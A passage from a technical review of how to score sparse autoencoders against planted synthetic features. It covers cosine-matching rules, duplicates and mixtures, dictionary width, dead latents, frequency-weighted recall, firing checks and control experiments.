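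The test for a merge is also much stricter than the test for a match. A matching latent can have up to 9.8% of its squared length outside the feature's direction, but a merged latent can have at most 0.25% outside the plane of the two features, which puts a unit-length latent within 0.05 of the plane. The latent u₄ fails this test, although it lies almost halfway between C and D. Its cosines with them are 0.71 and 0.70, so its distance from the plane is √(1 − 0.71² − 0.70²), or 0.077. An equal mixture of three perpendicular features also fails, because its distance from the plane of any two of them is 0.58.

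The absence of merges in Plascencia's 200 SAEs therefore rules out only latents that are almost pure mixtures of two features, not rougher mixtures or mixtures of three or more. Plascencia has published trained SAEs from the experiment, so other researchers could repeat the count with a looser tolerance.

Plascencia found splits only in the larger dictionaries. They occurred in 5 of the 20 SAEs with 512 latents and in none of the 180 with 256. In the quicker set of 3,300 SAEs, splits appeared in 34 of the 165 settings, and never in more than 30% of a setting's runs. By the 2τ² − 1 condition, the two latents in such a split have a cosine of at least 0.81 with each other. They could be exact copies or up to 36 degrees apart, so the definition doesn't distinguish copies from narrower variants.

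### Choosing how to give credit

Counting every match as correct makes precision easy to interpret, as the chance that a randomly chosen latent points close to a planted feature. That is what matters to a researcher who plans to inspect latents one at a time, for whom a second copy is harmless. However, adding copies of a matched latent can raise the score. The six extra copies of u₁ that raised any-match precision to 9/12 would lower one-to-one precision from 2/6 to 2/12.

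Object detection benchmarks use the stricter rule. If a program draws two boxes around the same dog, one counts as correct and the other as a false positive, because counting the boxes would suggest there were two dogs. The same reasoning applies when researchers use the number of latents to estimate how many concepts a network has. But this rule penalizes a second copy of a feature as much as a latent that matches no feature. In the example with a cutoff of 0.9, u₂ and u₅ would both count as false positives, although their cosines with A are 0.92 and 0.35.

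Peng and colleagues also use a stricter rule, exclusive matching, which counts a pair only if neither member has another partner above the cutoff. Copies and mixtures are then not counted, and neither are the features they match. In the six-latent example, exclusive matching finds one pair at 0.95, two at 0.93, one at 0.90 and none at 0.85. Lowering the cutoff can therefore reduce the count, which never happens with the other two rules. This makes exclusive matching a poor measure of recall, but a useful check on whether competing matches affect a result.

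Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, using a cutoff of 0.7, and the two matching rules gave similar results. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a partner under ordinary one-to-one matching, compared with 25% to 57% under exclusive matching.

Crediting groups of latents would help with splits. The feature with latents 30 degrees to either side would count as recovered, and so would the parent with five joint latents. This fits the view that a split is a legitimate, finer description of the feature. *Beyond SAEs*, for example, presents the beer bottle and golden retriever latents as evidence that its method finds more detailed concepts.

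That view is harder to defend for planted data, where the experimenter knows which variants exist. If the generator contains narrower features, they are in the cosine table and the latents can match them directly. Otherwise, the extra detail came from the SAE. Dorrell also shows that the training objective favours ever finer splits as the dictionary grows. With enough latents, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent, whatever concepts the data contain. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues describe larger dictionaries whose broad features are missing or warped because the sparsity penalty favoured more specific ones.

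Group credit also becomes meaningless unless the groups are small. If k perpendicular latents each have a cosine of c with a feature, their best combination has a cosine of c√k, so nine latents with cosines of 0.3 would together reach 0.9. Experimenters who credit groups should therefore fix a maximum group size in advance, and allow groups up to that size when scoring random dictionaries to estimate the chance level.

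A simpler approach is to report duplicates separately. SynthSAEBench does this in part with its uniqueness score, which falls when latents share a nearest feature, as copies do. But the score has no cutoff, so a dictionary can score well without matching any features. If each of 4,096 random latents were equally likely to be nearest to any of the 16,384 features, the score would be about 88%. The uniqueness score should therefore not be reported alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define it alongside the average cosine of one-to-one pairs, which would be low for a random dictionary.

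*Beyond SAEs* reports the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicates, along with counts of each. In one comparison, dictionaries of 12,288 latents trained on CLIP contained 5,564 duplicates on average. Adding a penalty on similar latents that fire together reduced this to one. On the language model Pythia-160M, the number fell from 3,191 to zero.

The same comparison shows why a matching score can't replace such a count. The researchers also matched latents one to one between dictionaries trained from different random starting points. On CLIP, the average cosine was 0.85 for the dictionaries with thousands of duplicates and 0.78 for those with almost none. Removing the duplicates lowered the first score. One-to-one matching had not stopped the duplicates from inflating it, because both dictionaries contained copies that could be paired with each other. Planted features avoid this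 problem if the experimenter plants each one only once.

For planted data, subtracting the number of one-to-one matches from the number of latents that pass under the any-match rule gives the number of duplicates without an extra cutoff. In the example at 0.9, this is 3 − 2 = 1. Some of the latents counted this way may be narrower variants rather than copies, and their cosines with one another help to distinguish the two. Mixtures need a separate search, for example for latents whose squared cosines with two nearly perpendicular features add up to at least 0.9, although neither cosine alone reaches the cutoff.

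One-to-one recall and precision, together with these two counts, keep most of the information that a single score would lose. For the six-latent example at 0.9, the report would list two recovered features (A and B), one duplicate (u₂) and one mixture of the two missing features (u₄). Latents u₃ and u₅ fall into neither count, although u₃ is nearly a mixture because its squared cosines with B and C sum to 0.86.

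## Dictionary width, dead latents and rare features

If a dictionary has 4,096 latents and there are 16,384 planted features, recall is only 25% even when every latent perfectly matches a different feature. Precision and recall are fractions, so they depend on which latents and features the experimenter counts as well as on what the SAE learned.

### How width limits the scores

Under the one-to-one rule, the number of matches K cannot exceed the number of features N or the number of latents M. Therefore

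$$\text{recall} = \frac{K}{N} \le \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{K}{M} \le \frac{N}{M}$$

Width limits recall in a narrow dictionary and precision in a wide one. The table gives the best scores a flawless dictionary could get.

| Set-up | Features (N) | Latents (M) | Highest recall | Highest precision | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia, smaller dictionary | 256 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
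| Plascencia, larger dictionary | 256 | 512 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 3,200 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 4,096 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |

The two scores also share a numerator, K, so precision equals recall times N/M. Plascencia's SAEs with 512 latents matched 3.6% of the 256 features at a cutoff of 0.95, so their precision was 1.8%. F1 depends on the same K, so reporting all three scores under this rule gives no more information than reporting one.

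The any-match rule gives separate values for precision and recall, because several latents can match one feature. It also removes the limit on precision, since all 512 latents could match a feature. The limit on recall usually remains. In SynthSAEBench, no latent is likely to match two features at cutoffs above about 0.78, so recall cannot exceed 25% there under either rule.

Width also limits the average best cosine if the average is taken over the planted features. A latent shared equally by m perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√m with each of them, and with M latents and N features the average can be at most √(M/N). For SynthSAEBench at the recommended width, that is 0.5. Overlap between the features raises the limit, to 0.63 if every pair had a cosine of 0.2. Korznikov and colleagues report averages of 0.64 and 0.83 for two TopK SAEs on this benchmark, so they must have averaged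 over the latents instead or trained a wider dictionary.

### Scoring a dictionary that is too small

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a narrow dictionary because they expect SAEs for language models to always have fewer latents than the model has features. An experimenter who does the same needs a metric on which a good narrow dictionary can score well.

One option is to divide the number of matches by the smaller of M and N, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do for their average cosine. The best possible score is then 100% at any width. But this score is just the larger of precision and recall, so it equals precision for a narrow dictionary and recall for a wide one.

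The score can therefore mislead when dictionaries differ in width. Suppose one SAE has 1,024 latents and matches 900 of the 16,384 features, while another has 4,096 latents and matches 2,800. Their scores are 88% and 68%, although the larger SAE found about three times as many features. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern when matching latents between SAEs trained on two different embedding models. Wider SAEs had more matching pairs, but the pairs generally made up a smaller share of each dictionary. If a dictionary is wider than the planted set, the surplus latents do not lower the score.

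Another option is to score only the features that the dictionary could be expected to hold. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* divides the SynthSAEBench features this way. The features are numbered roughly from most to least frequent, and the paper assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns approximately the first 4,096. It uses the other 12,288 as negative controls, since a good benchmark should not reward an SAE for features it isn't tracking. The paper applies this split to tasks that test what latents can detect, but it would also work for recall at a cosine cutoff.

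The choice matters even for a single SAE. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents has 3,000 one-to-one matches, 2,700 of them with the first 4,096 features. Its recall is 18% over all the features, 73% after dividing by the smaller of M and N, and 66% over the first 4,096. The last two figures differ because 300 latents match rarer features. Those matches are geometrically correct, but the restricted score doesn't count them.

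The assumption behind the split is also doubtful near the boundary. SynthSAEBench arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. The top three levels contain 2,688 features, so the first 4,096 include only 1,408 of the 8,192 features at the lowest level. The other 6,784 are excluded, although all their parents are included. Training favors mixing some of these children into the latents for their parents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this feature hedging as a fault that better SAE designs should fix. On that view, the restricted score sets a sensible target, even if no current SAE learns exactly the first 4,096 features.

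Comparisons between an SAE and another method need the same care. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier to detect each of the first 4,096 features and got an average F1 of 0.97 for firing, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap is probably real, but the two averages cover different sets of features. The classifiers' scores are averaged over that fixed list, while the SAE's are averaged over its latents, each paired with the feature it resembles most, so some features can be counted several times and others left out.

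### Dead latents and features that never occur

A dead latent takes up a place in the dictionary but doesn't help reconstruct any input. Few dead latents point at planted features, so leaving them out of M usually raises precision, even though the SAE has learned nothing more. Similarly, leaving out features that never occur in the evaluation sample usually raises recall, because these are the rarest features and the SAE is least likely to have learned them.

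The two exclusions overlap. A latent that has perfectly learned a rare feature should fire only when that feature is present. If the feature never occurs in the evaluation sample, the latent looks dead, and the experimenter throws out a correct match.

In a hypothetical example, an SAE with 80 latents is trained on 100 planted features and has 48 one-to-one matches. On the evaluation sample, 20 latents never fire and 25 features never occur. Three of the matches pair a silent latent with an absent feature, and the other 45 pair a latent that fires with a feature that occurs.

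| What the experimenter leaves out | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48/100 = 48% | 48/80 = 60% | 0.53 |
| Dead latents | 45/100 = 45% | 45/60 = 75% | 0.56 |
| Absent features | 45/75 = 60% | 45/80 = 56% | 0.58 |
| Both | 45/75 = 60% | 45/60 = 75% | 0.67 |

F1 rises from 0.53 to 0.67 with no change to the SAE. An experimenter who shortens the list of features also has to remove the three matches with absent features from the numerator, because dividing all 48 matches by 75 would overstate recall at 64%.

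The size of the evaluation sample affects both exclusions. A feature that occurs with probability p is absent from n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. One of the data sets that Korznikov and colleagues built has 3,200 features, and the rarest occur about once in 316,000 samples. About 29% of the 3,200 would be absent from an evaluation sample of 10,000, about 9% from a sample of 100,000, and only three or four features from a sample of a million. Anyone who left out absent features could therefore raise recall by testing on less data.

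Definitions of "dead" also vary. Plascencia counts a latent as live if it fires on at least one evaluation sample. In their tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues called a latent dead if its activation frequency was below one in a million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the supposedly dead latents in their SAEs still fired, but very rarely.

With planted data, it is simplest to count every planted feature and every latent. The experimenter knows all N directions, including any missing from a particular sample, and can compare them with the decoder without running the SAE. The number of dead latents can go next to the scores. Peng and colleagues keep dead latents in the denominator when they report the share of a dictionary that has a match. Precision among live latents is still useful to someone who plans to study only those latents, as long as it is labeled that way.

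Leaving out features that never occurred during training is easier to justify, since the SAE had no chance to learn them. Large training sets rarely miss a feature entirely. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire with a probability of about 0.0005, so each occurs roughly 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training samples.

Keeping dead latents in the score can also help explain a bad result. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did much worse when few latents could be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced this mainly to dead latents. When they changed the training loss to revive these latents, fewer stayed dead and the scores improved.

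### Equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues avoided the width problem by giving each SAE as many latents as there were planted features, 3,200 of each in 100 dimensions. Earlier synthetic tests typically used about two features per dimension, which the researchers considered too easy. They used 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least that many latents per dimension.

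The data has two versions. In one, every feature is present in 0.625% of samples. In the other, feature frequencies range from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a feature is as likely to have a frequency between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.1% and 1%. Both versions average about 20 active features per sample.

The researchers trained four SAE designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) on each version, all set to use 20 active latents per sample, the correct number. TopK applies this limit to each sample, while BatchTopK applies it to the average over a batch, so some samples can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. The table gives recall under the any-match rule at their cutoff of 0.8, which is a loose test.

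| SAE design | Recall, equal frequencies | Recall, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.09% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

The Matryoshka figure for equal frequencies comes from Shi and colleagues and corresponds to one feature. The three designs that failed with equal frequencies still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

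Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because a strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions. They do not recommend TopK for language models on the basis of this result. When they trained TopK SAEs on a real model, versions with partly random, frozen weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, as with the other designs. They concluded that TopK's success on planted features was an artifact of the simplified data.

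The ranking of the other designs is not settled either. Matryoshka had the lowest average cosine of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on SynthSAEBench, but the highest of the five that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested on the same benchmark. The two groups used different training settings and averages. Dead latents may also contribute to the disagreement, since Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to them, and dead-latent counts from both groups would help test this.

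Unequal frequencies made the task harder for TopK but easier for the other three designs, which went from recovering almost no features to recovering between 224 and 288. Nearly all of these were among the most common, though Matryoshka found slightly more features of middling frequency and missed some of the most common ones. A feature seems to be easier to learn when it is common relative to the others, perhaps because learning it then removes a larger share of the error. Absolute frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because every feature in the equal version occurs in 0.625% of samples, which would put it among the most common quarter of features in the unequal version, yet BatchTopK recovered almost none of them.

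### Recall weighted by frequency

Plain recall counts a feature that occurs in every tenth sample the same as one that occurs in every hundred-thousandth. An alternative is to weight each feature by its frequency p_i:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, r_i \ge \tau} p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the frequencies of the recovered features only. If all frequencies are equal, the result equals plain recall.

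Suppose 10 common features each occur in 20% of samples and 90 rare features each occur in 0.1%. Samples then contain an average of 2.09 features, of which 2.00 are common. An SAE that recovers only the 10 common features has a plain recall of 10% and a weighted recall of 2.00/2.09, or 96%.

Plain recall is the share of planted features that the SAE found. Weighted recall is the probability that the dictionary has a direction for a feature occurrence picked at random from the data. Someone who wants to catalogue everything a network represents needs plain recall, while weighted recall is more relevant for describing typical inputs. Weighted recall can be high even when the dictionary misses every rare feature, so it should not be the only score in a paper.

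For the unequal data of Korznikov and colleagues, we can calculate the maximum possible weighted recall from the range of feature frequencies. The most common 43% of features account for almost 99% of occurrences, so TopK would have a weighted recall of almost 99% if it recovered exactly those features. The most common 7% to 9% account for 50% to 59% of occurrences, so the other three SAEs could score no higher than that. The true value is somewhat lower for any SAE that missed a common feature and found a rarer one instead.

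These figures partly explain how an SAE can reconstruct data well despite low plain recall, since common features contribute most of the variance. When features are equally frequent, however, weighted recall is as low as plain recall, so BatchTopK must have explained most of the variance with directions that match no single feature.

Recall within frequency bands is more informative than either total. Korznikov and colleagues plot recovery against frequency, which shows directly that the rare features are missing. Three of the designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, also miss most of the common features. About 744 of the 3,200 features have frequencies within a factor of ten of the maximum. Even if every feature that one of these designs recovered were in this group, its recall within the group would be below 40%.

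### When a small dictionary finds the common features

The theorem that Peng and colleagues proved about small dictionaries states how common a feature must be. It compares each feature with all the features for which the dictionary has no room. Put the features in order from most to least common, so that p₁ is the highest frequency. For a dictionary with M latents, the "tail mass" is the total frequency of everything after the Mth feature:

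$$T(M) = \sum_{j=M+1}^{N} p_j$$

For any cosine cutoff below 1, there is a constant C such that the dictionary recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\, T(M)$$

The constant is independent of M and N but can depend on the cutoff and on other properties of the data. The theorem does not give its value.

In the example with 10 common and 90 rare features, a dictionary of 10 latents leaves out all the rare ones, so the tail mass is 90 × 0.001 = 0.09. Each common feature has a frequency of 0.2, about 2.2 times the tail mass. With 50 latents, the tail mass falls to 0.05 and the ratio rises to 4. A rare feature's frequency is then only 2% of the tail mass, so the theorem is unlikely to cover it unless the dictionary has room for nearly all the features.

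The result also depends on several conditions:

- Every sample contains the same number of features, and the dictionary may use that many latents per sample.
- Each feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature, and the strengths of the active features vary over a full range of combinations.
- Different sparse combinations of features give clearly different data vectors, and the same holds for combinations of latents.
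- The dictionary's squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

The last condition matters for the failures that Korznikov and colleagues observed. With 3,200 latents for 3,200 features, there is no tail, so every feature is common enough. But a dictionary of that size could in principle reconstruct the data perfectly, so the lowest possible error is zero. Any constant multiple of zero is also zero, and these SAEs leave 30% of the variance unexplained. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, whether or not they meet its other conditions.

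It also does not support the assumption that an SAE trained on SynthSAEBench learns the first 4,096 features. The other 12,288 features each have a firing probability of at least 0.0005, so the tail mass is at least 6.1. No feature has a probability above 0.4, so even the most common feature would meet the condition only if C were below about 0.07. The benchmark's parent and child features also break the rule that, for any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other.

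Peng and colleagues have a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that some latents fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and each child, but not that they point in the same directions. An SAE could meet this guarantee and still have low recall at a cosine cutoff.

Even where the main theorem applies, it guarantees the recovery of only a few features. If the frequency of the ith feature is proportional to 1/i², the guaranteed number grows with the square root of the dictionary width M, so quadrupling the width only about doubles the number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than the theorem guarantees.

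They also tested a prediction of the theorem on SAEs trained on real text embeddings. If small dictionaries learn the most common features, larger ones trained on the same data should contain them too. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at a cosine cutoff of 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents, and the more common features were more likely to persist. This fits the theorem, but the true features of those embeddings are unknown, and a mixture of features would also persist if several SAEs learned it in the same way.

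## Checking that a matched latent has recovered the feature

A cosine match tests only the latent's decoder direction, but the encoder determines when the latent fires. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about language models, where two latents with similar decoder directions can be active on different words. Likewise, a latent can match a planted feature almost perfectly but never fire when the feature is present, or fire on exactly the right samples but fail the cosine cutoff.

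### Matched latents that never fire

Bal looked for silent matches in the eight-dimensional toy network that keeps 22 of its 32 features. Each feature is present in 5% of samples, so a sample contains about 1.1 of the 22 on average. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activity and compared two of them, one with k = 4 active latents per sample and the other with k = 13, a deliberately poor choice.

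For each of the 22 features, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine, generated 500 samples containing only that feature, and recorded how often the latent fired. In the k = 13 SAE, 17 of the 22 latents never fired. In the k = 4 SAE, 2 of the 22 never fired, although both had cosines above 0.9999.

Bal's abstract overstates the result by describing the 17 as features that passed a cutoff of 0.90. They were the best available matches, and the paper names only one above the cutoff, with a cosine of 0.92. The k = 13 SAE had a recall of 11%, or two or three features, so most of the 17 must have failed the cutoff.

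Bal got a cleaner count in a second experiment by retraining both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable and counting only matches at 0.90 or above.

| SAE | Features matched at 0.90 | Matched latents that never fired | Cosines of the silent latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) | 0.9997, 0.9998 |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |

All five failures occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and Bal ignored the cosine's sign. Features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. The k = 4 SAE learned a latent that points along feature 1. This latent fired on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8, but it counted as a match for both. Signed cosines would have rejected all five matches without a firing test.

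Silent latents with the correct sign seem to be rarer. When Bal ran the same code on Windows instead of Linux, the k = 13 SAE had one more match and one more silent latent. That latent had a cosine of 0.924, and its feature had no opposite partner. Bal attributes its silence to other latents with slightly larger activations, which took TopK's 13 places. Its activation was so close to the level needed for a place, and its cosine so close to the cutoff, that rounding differences between the two systems changed the count.

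These experiments show convincingly that a latent with a nearly perfect cosine can be silent, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. They use one small network, and the second experiment has one training run per SAE. Recall for the k = 13 SAE also rose from 11% to 82% between the two experiments, so its failure rate is unlikely to be stable.

### Correct latents that fail the cutoff

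The opposite error can occur with nested features, because the direction of the child's latent is not fully determined. An identity from Peng and colleagues shows how far its cosine can fall. Let f₁ be the parent's direction and f₂ the child's, with amounts c₁ and c₂. Then for any λ ≥ 0,

$$c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 = (c_1 + \lambda c_2)\, f_1 + c_2\,(f_2 - \lambda f_1)$$

The left side is the planted description. On the right, the child's latent points along f₂ − λf₁ instead of f₂, and the two terms containing λ cancel.

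For example, take f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and λ = 0.5. A sample with 2 units of the parent and 1 of the child is the point (2, 1). The parent's latent now activates at 2.5 and contributes (2.5, 0), while the child's latent contributes (−0.5, 1), so the two still sum to (2, 1).

The latents also fire on the same samples as before. The child latent's activation is still c₂. The parent latent's activation, c₁ + λc₂, is positive exactly when the parent is present, because the child never appears without the parent. If it did, the parent latent would fire on those samples too.

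The cosine does change. When the two features are perpendicular, the new child direction has a dot product of 1 with f₂ and a length of √(1 + λ²), so

$$\cos(f_2 - \lambda f_1,\; f_2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

At λ = 0.5 the cosine similarity is 0.894, just below a cutoff of 0.9. A cutoff of 0.95 rejects the latent once λ exceeds 0.33. With a cutoff of 0.9, the SAE in the example would have precision and recall of 1/2, the same scores as for absorption, even though both of its latents fire correctly.

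Whether training produces such latents depends partly on the sparsity method. If the parent and child both have strength 1 and decoder directions have length 1, the planted solution needs 2 units of total activation and the solution with λ = 0.5 needs 2.62, so the classic sparsity penalty favours the planted solution over that one. The penalty is lower still for negative values of λ, which add some of the parent to the child latent's direction. At λ = −1, the parent latent's activation falls to zero whenever the child is present, which is absorption. TopK does not penalize the size of activations. The solutions with λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 have the same error and the same number of active latents, so the TopK objective does not favour the planted directions.

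In a benchmark with feature hierarchies, a low cosine is not enough to show that the SAE missed a child feature. In SynthSAEBench, 10,752 of the 16,384 features have a parent, and the deepest have three ancestors. If a latent's direction is the child's direction minus 0.3 times each of three perpendicular ancestors, its cosine with the child is only 0.89. It is clearer to report recall separately for features with and without parents, and to check when the latent fires before counting a child as missed.

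An experimenter could also remove the parent's direction from both the latent and the child before computing their cosine. This raises the cosine in the example to 1, but it also gives a cosine of 1 for an absorbed latent pointing along f₁ + f₂. To tell the two latents apart, the experimenter has to check whether the parent's latent still fires when the child is present.

The identity cannot explain the low recall in Plascencia's experiment, because the setting without any parent–child pairs also had no features with a best cosine of 0.90.

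### Does the latent fire, stay silent and carry the feature?

Three further checks can establish what a cosine match leaves open. It makes sense to run them in order of cost.

The cheapest check is whether the latent fires when the feature is present. This requires only the encoder and a set of samples that contain the feature:

$$\text{firing recall} = \frac{\#\{\text{samples where the feature is present and the latent fires}\}}{\#\{\text{samples where the feature is present}\}}$$

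This check alone finds every silent latent in Bal's experiments. But Bal's samples contained one feature at a time. An absorbed parent's latent goes silent only when the child is present, so it would pass that test. The experimenter should also use ordinary samples from the generator. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench occur about once in 2,000 samples, so collecting 500 examples of one takes about a million samples.

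Next, the latent should stay silent when the feature is absent:

$$\text{firing precision} = \frac{\#\{\text{samples where the feature is present and the latent fires}\}}{\#\{\text{samples where the latent fires}\}}$$

Here the samples must contain features at their natural frequencies. Suppose a latent fires on every sample with one of those rare features and on 1% of the samples without it. The latent's precision is 99% in a test set where half the samples contain the feature, but about 5% at the natural frequency, because far more samples lack the feature.

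The last check is whether removing the latent removes the feature's contribution. The experimenter encodes a sample, sets the latent's activation to zero and decodes again. This changes the reconstruction by a_j w_j, the latent's activation times its decoder direction. The change should equal c_i f_i, the amount of the feature times its planted direction. A latent can pass both firing checks and still fail this one. For example, if two copies of a latent share a feature equally, removing one takes away only half of the feature's contribution.

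Activations can also be too small. Bal took an SAE trained with the classic penalty, kept the same latents active on each sample, and adjusted only their activations to minimize reconstruction error. The activations rose by 22.5% on average, because the penalty had shrunk them. For a TopK SAE, the average change was close to zero. Removing a latent from the penalized SAE would therefore tend to remove too little of its feature.

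In Bal's main removal test, the reconstruction also passed through the rest of the toy network. Bal divided the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. In the repeatable experiment, the median ratio was 134 for the k = 4 SAE and 68 for the k = 13 SAE. Among latents that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of this ratio was 0.86 for the k = 4 SAE (21 matches) and 0.47 for the k = 13 SAE (18 matches). Cosine therefore predicted the ratio less well in the k = 13 SAE, which was the worse of the two, although both samples were small.

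Researchers who want to use a latent for steering also need to test turning it on when the feature is absent, which can give different results from removing it. The latent shared by features 1 and 8 never fires for feature 8, so removing it has no effect there. But when Bal forced its activation to be negative, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The latent's direction is therefore useful for steering feature 8, even though the latent cannot detect it.

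### Direction and firing scores favour different sparsity levels

The SAE with the highest average cosine, which scores directions, can also differ from the one with the highest F1, which scores firing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* compares the two scores across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. The SAEs cover five designs and seven sparsity levels, from 15 to 45 active latents per sample.

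For four of the designs, the firing score was highest at or near 15 active latents and fell steadily as that number rose. For the fifth, Matryoshka, it peaked at about 25 to 30. The direction score rose gently or levelled off, and stayed above 0.55.

False firings explain much of the difference. When more latents can be active at once, they detect more of the features that are present but also fire more often when their features are absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that firing recall rose while firing precision fell. Cosine scores are not computed from activations, so extra firings do not lower them directly. Choosing the sparsity level by cosine alone would tend to produce latents that fire too often.

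When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths in the data more variable, the direction score improved and F1 fell for every SAE. They suggest that the wider range of strengths made directions easier to learn but made weak occurrences hard to distinguish from interference.

### Controls for the scoring code

A mistake in the scoring code can produce a surprising score, so the experimenter should also score dictionaries whose correct score is known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses three kinds of control that also suit planted features.

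| Control | What it tests | Expected cosine score | Expected firing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained dictionary | Whether the score needs any learning | Chance level | Low |
| Trained SAE with shuffled decoder rows | Whether the score links each decoder direction to its own encoder | Unchanged | Much lower |
| Perfect oracle | Whether the code gives full credit to a correct answer | The maximum for its width | 1 |

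An untrained dictionary can match some features by chance. In eight dimensions, 128 random latents would match about 11% of features at an absolute cosine of 0.9. Bal's k = 13 SAEs had the same average recall in the original three-run comparison, so their matches are no evidence that training found the features.

Shuffling the decoder rows gives each latent another latent's decoder direction. This ruins the SAE, because a latent that detects one feature now adds a different one to the reconstruction. However, the dictionary still contains the same directions. The shuffle only reorders the columns of the cosine table, so no cosine score changes, including recall, precision and the average cosine under either matching rule.

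Shuffling the decoder directions can change a firing score only if the score uses the decoder to choose which latent to test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's F1 does this, so it should fall sharply. Peng and colleagues' firing criterion ignores decoder directions, so shuffling would not change their result.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* demonstrates the problem with an SAE for the language model Gemma 2. One test uses a simple classifier to predict whether a text has some property from a few latents' activations. Its accuracy was 85.8% with the original SAE and 85.7% after shuffling. In a test that edits the model's activity through the decoder, shuffling lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about the same number of active latents, still reached 74.4% in the classification test.

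The perfect oracle has planted features as its decoder directions and their true amounts as its activations. For SynthSAEBench it contains the first 4,096 features, so its average cosine and firing F1 should be 1, and its recall over all 16,384 features should be 25%. Any other result points to an error in the code or a flaw in the score. One test in the SynthSAEBench paper measures how well removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue. It ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, which is a good reason to distrust that test.

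An ordinary oracle would not reveal whether the scoring code ignores signs, because all its cosines are positive. Reversing every decoder direction tests for this. With nonnegative activations and nearly perpendicular features, a signed score should then find no matches, while an absolute score still gives full credit. Bal found a real sign error with a similar test. The steering code always pushed a latent in the positive direction, so it measured an effect of exactly zero for a latent that pointed opposite to its feature.

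Small hand-made cases can test the remaining rules. Plascencia checked values on either side of each cutoff, dictionaries with dead latents, and a two-feature example with a known best solution. These tests take little effort, and they find errors that are easy to miss when the percentage looks plausible.

### Repeated runs and zero successes

Training the same SAE from different random starting points shows how much its score varies by chance. In Bal's comparison, all three k = 4 runs matched every feature. For an SAE with the classic penalty and similar sparsity, recall averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a single run could have been misleading.

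Results across the features of one SAE cannot replace results from separate training runs, because the SAE's latents train together. For instance, one latent that learns a mixture of two features can leave both unmatched. Bal's 2 silent latents out of 22 therefore do not show how much the failure rate would vary between runs.

Repeated runs are also informative when none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

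$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

None of Plascencia's 200 SAEs recovered the whole dictionary, which puts an upper bound of 1.49% on the average success rate across the ten settings. Each setting had only 20 runs, so the bound for any one setting is 13.9%. A setting with a true success rate of 10% would still produce 20 failures in 20 runs about 12% of the time.

The bound also applies only to what varied between runs. Plascencia's runs within a setting had different starting points but the same planted features and training data, so they give little evidence about the success rate on another random dictionary of planted features.

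The same formula applies to a latent that "never fires". With no firings in 500 samples, the true firing rate on such samples could still be up to 0.6%, which is low enough to reject the match. With no firings in only eight samples, the rate could be as high as 31%.

### When the properties are known but their directions are not

Networks that play board games fall between planted data and language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* cites work by Karvonen and colleagues on Othello and chess. A program can read the true state of the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square, but nobody chose the direction that represents this fact in the network, so there is no known direction to compare with the latents by cosine similarity. Instead, a latent counts as a match if its firing predicts the property accurately enough to pass a cutoff.

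This criterion tests firing directly, but with thousands of latents and many possible activation thresholds, some combination may predict a property well by chance. Peng and colleagues addressed this in a similar test on text with known properties, such as a word's first letters. They chose the best latent and threshold on one set of examples and computed F1 on another.

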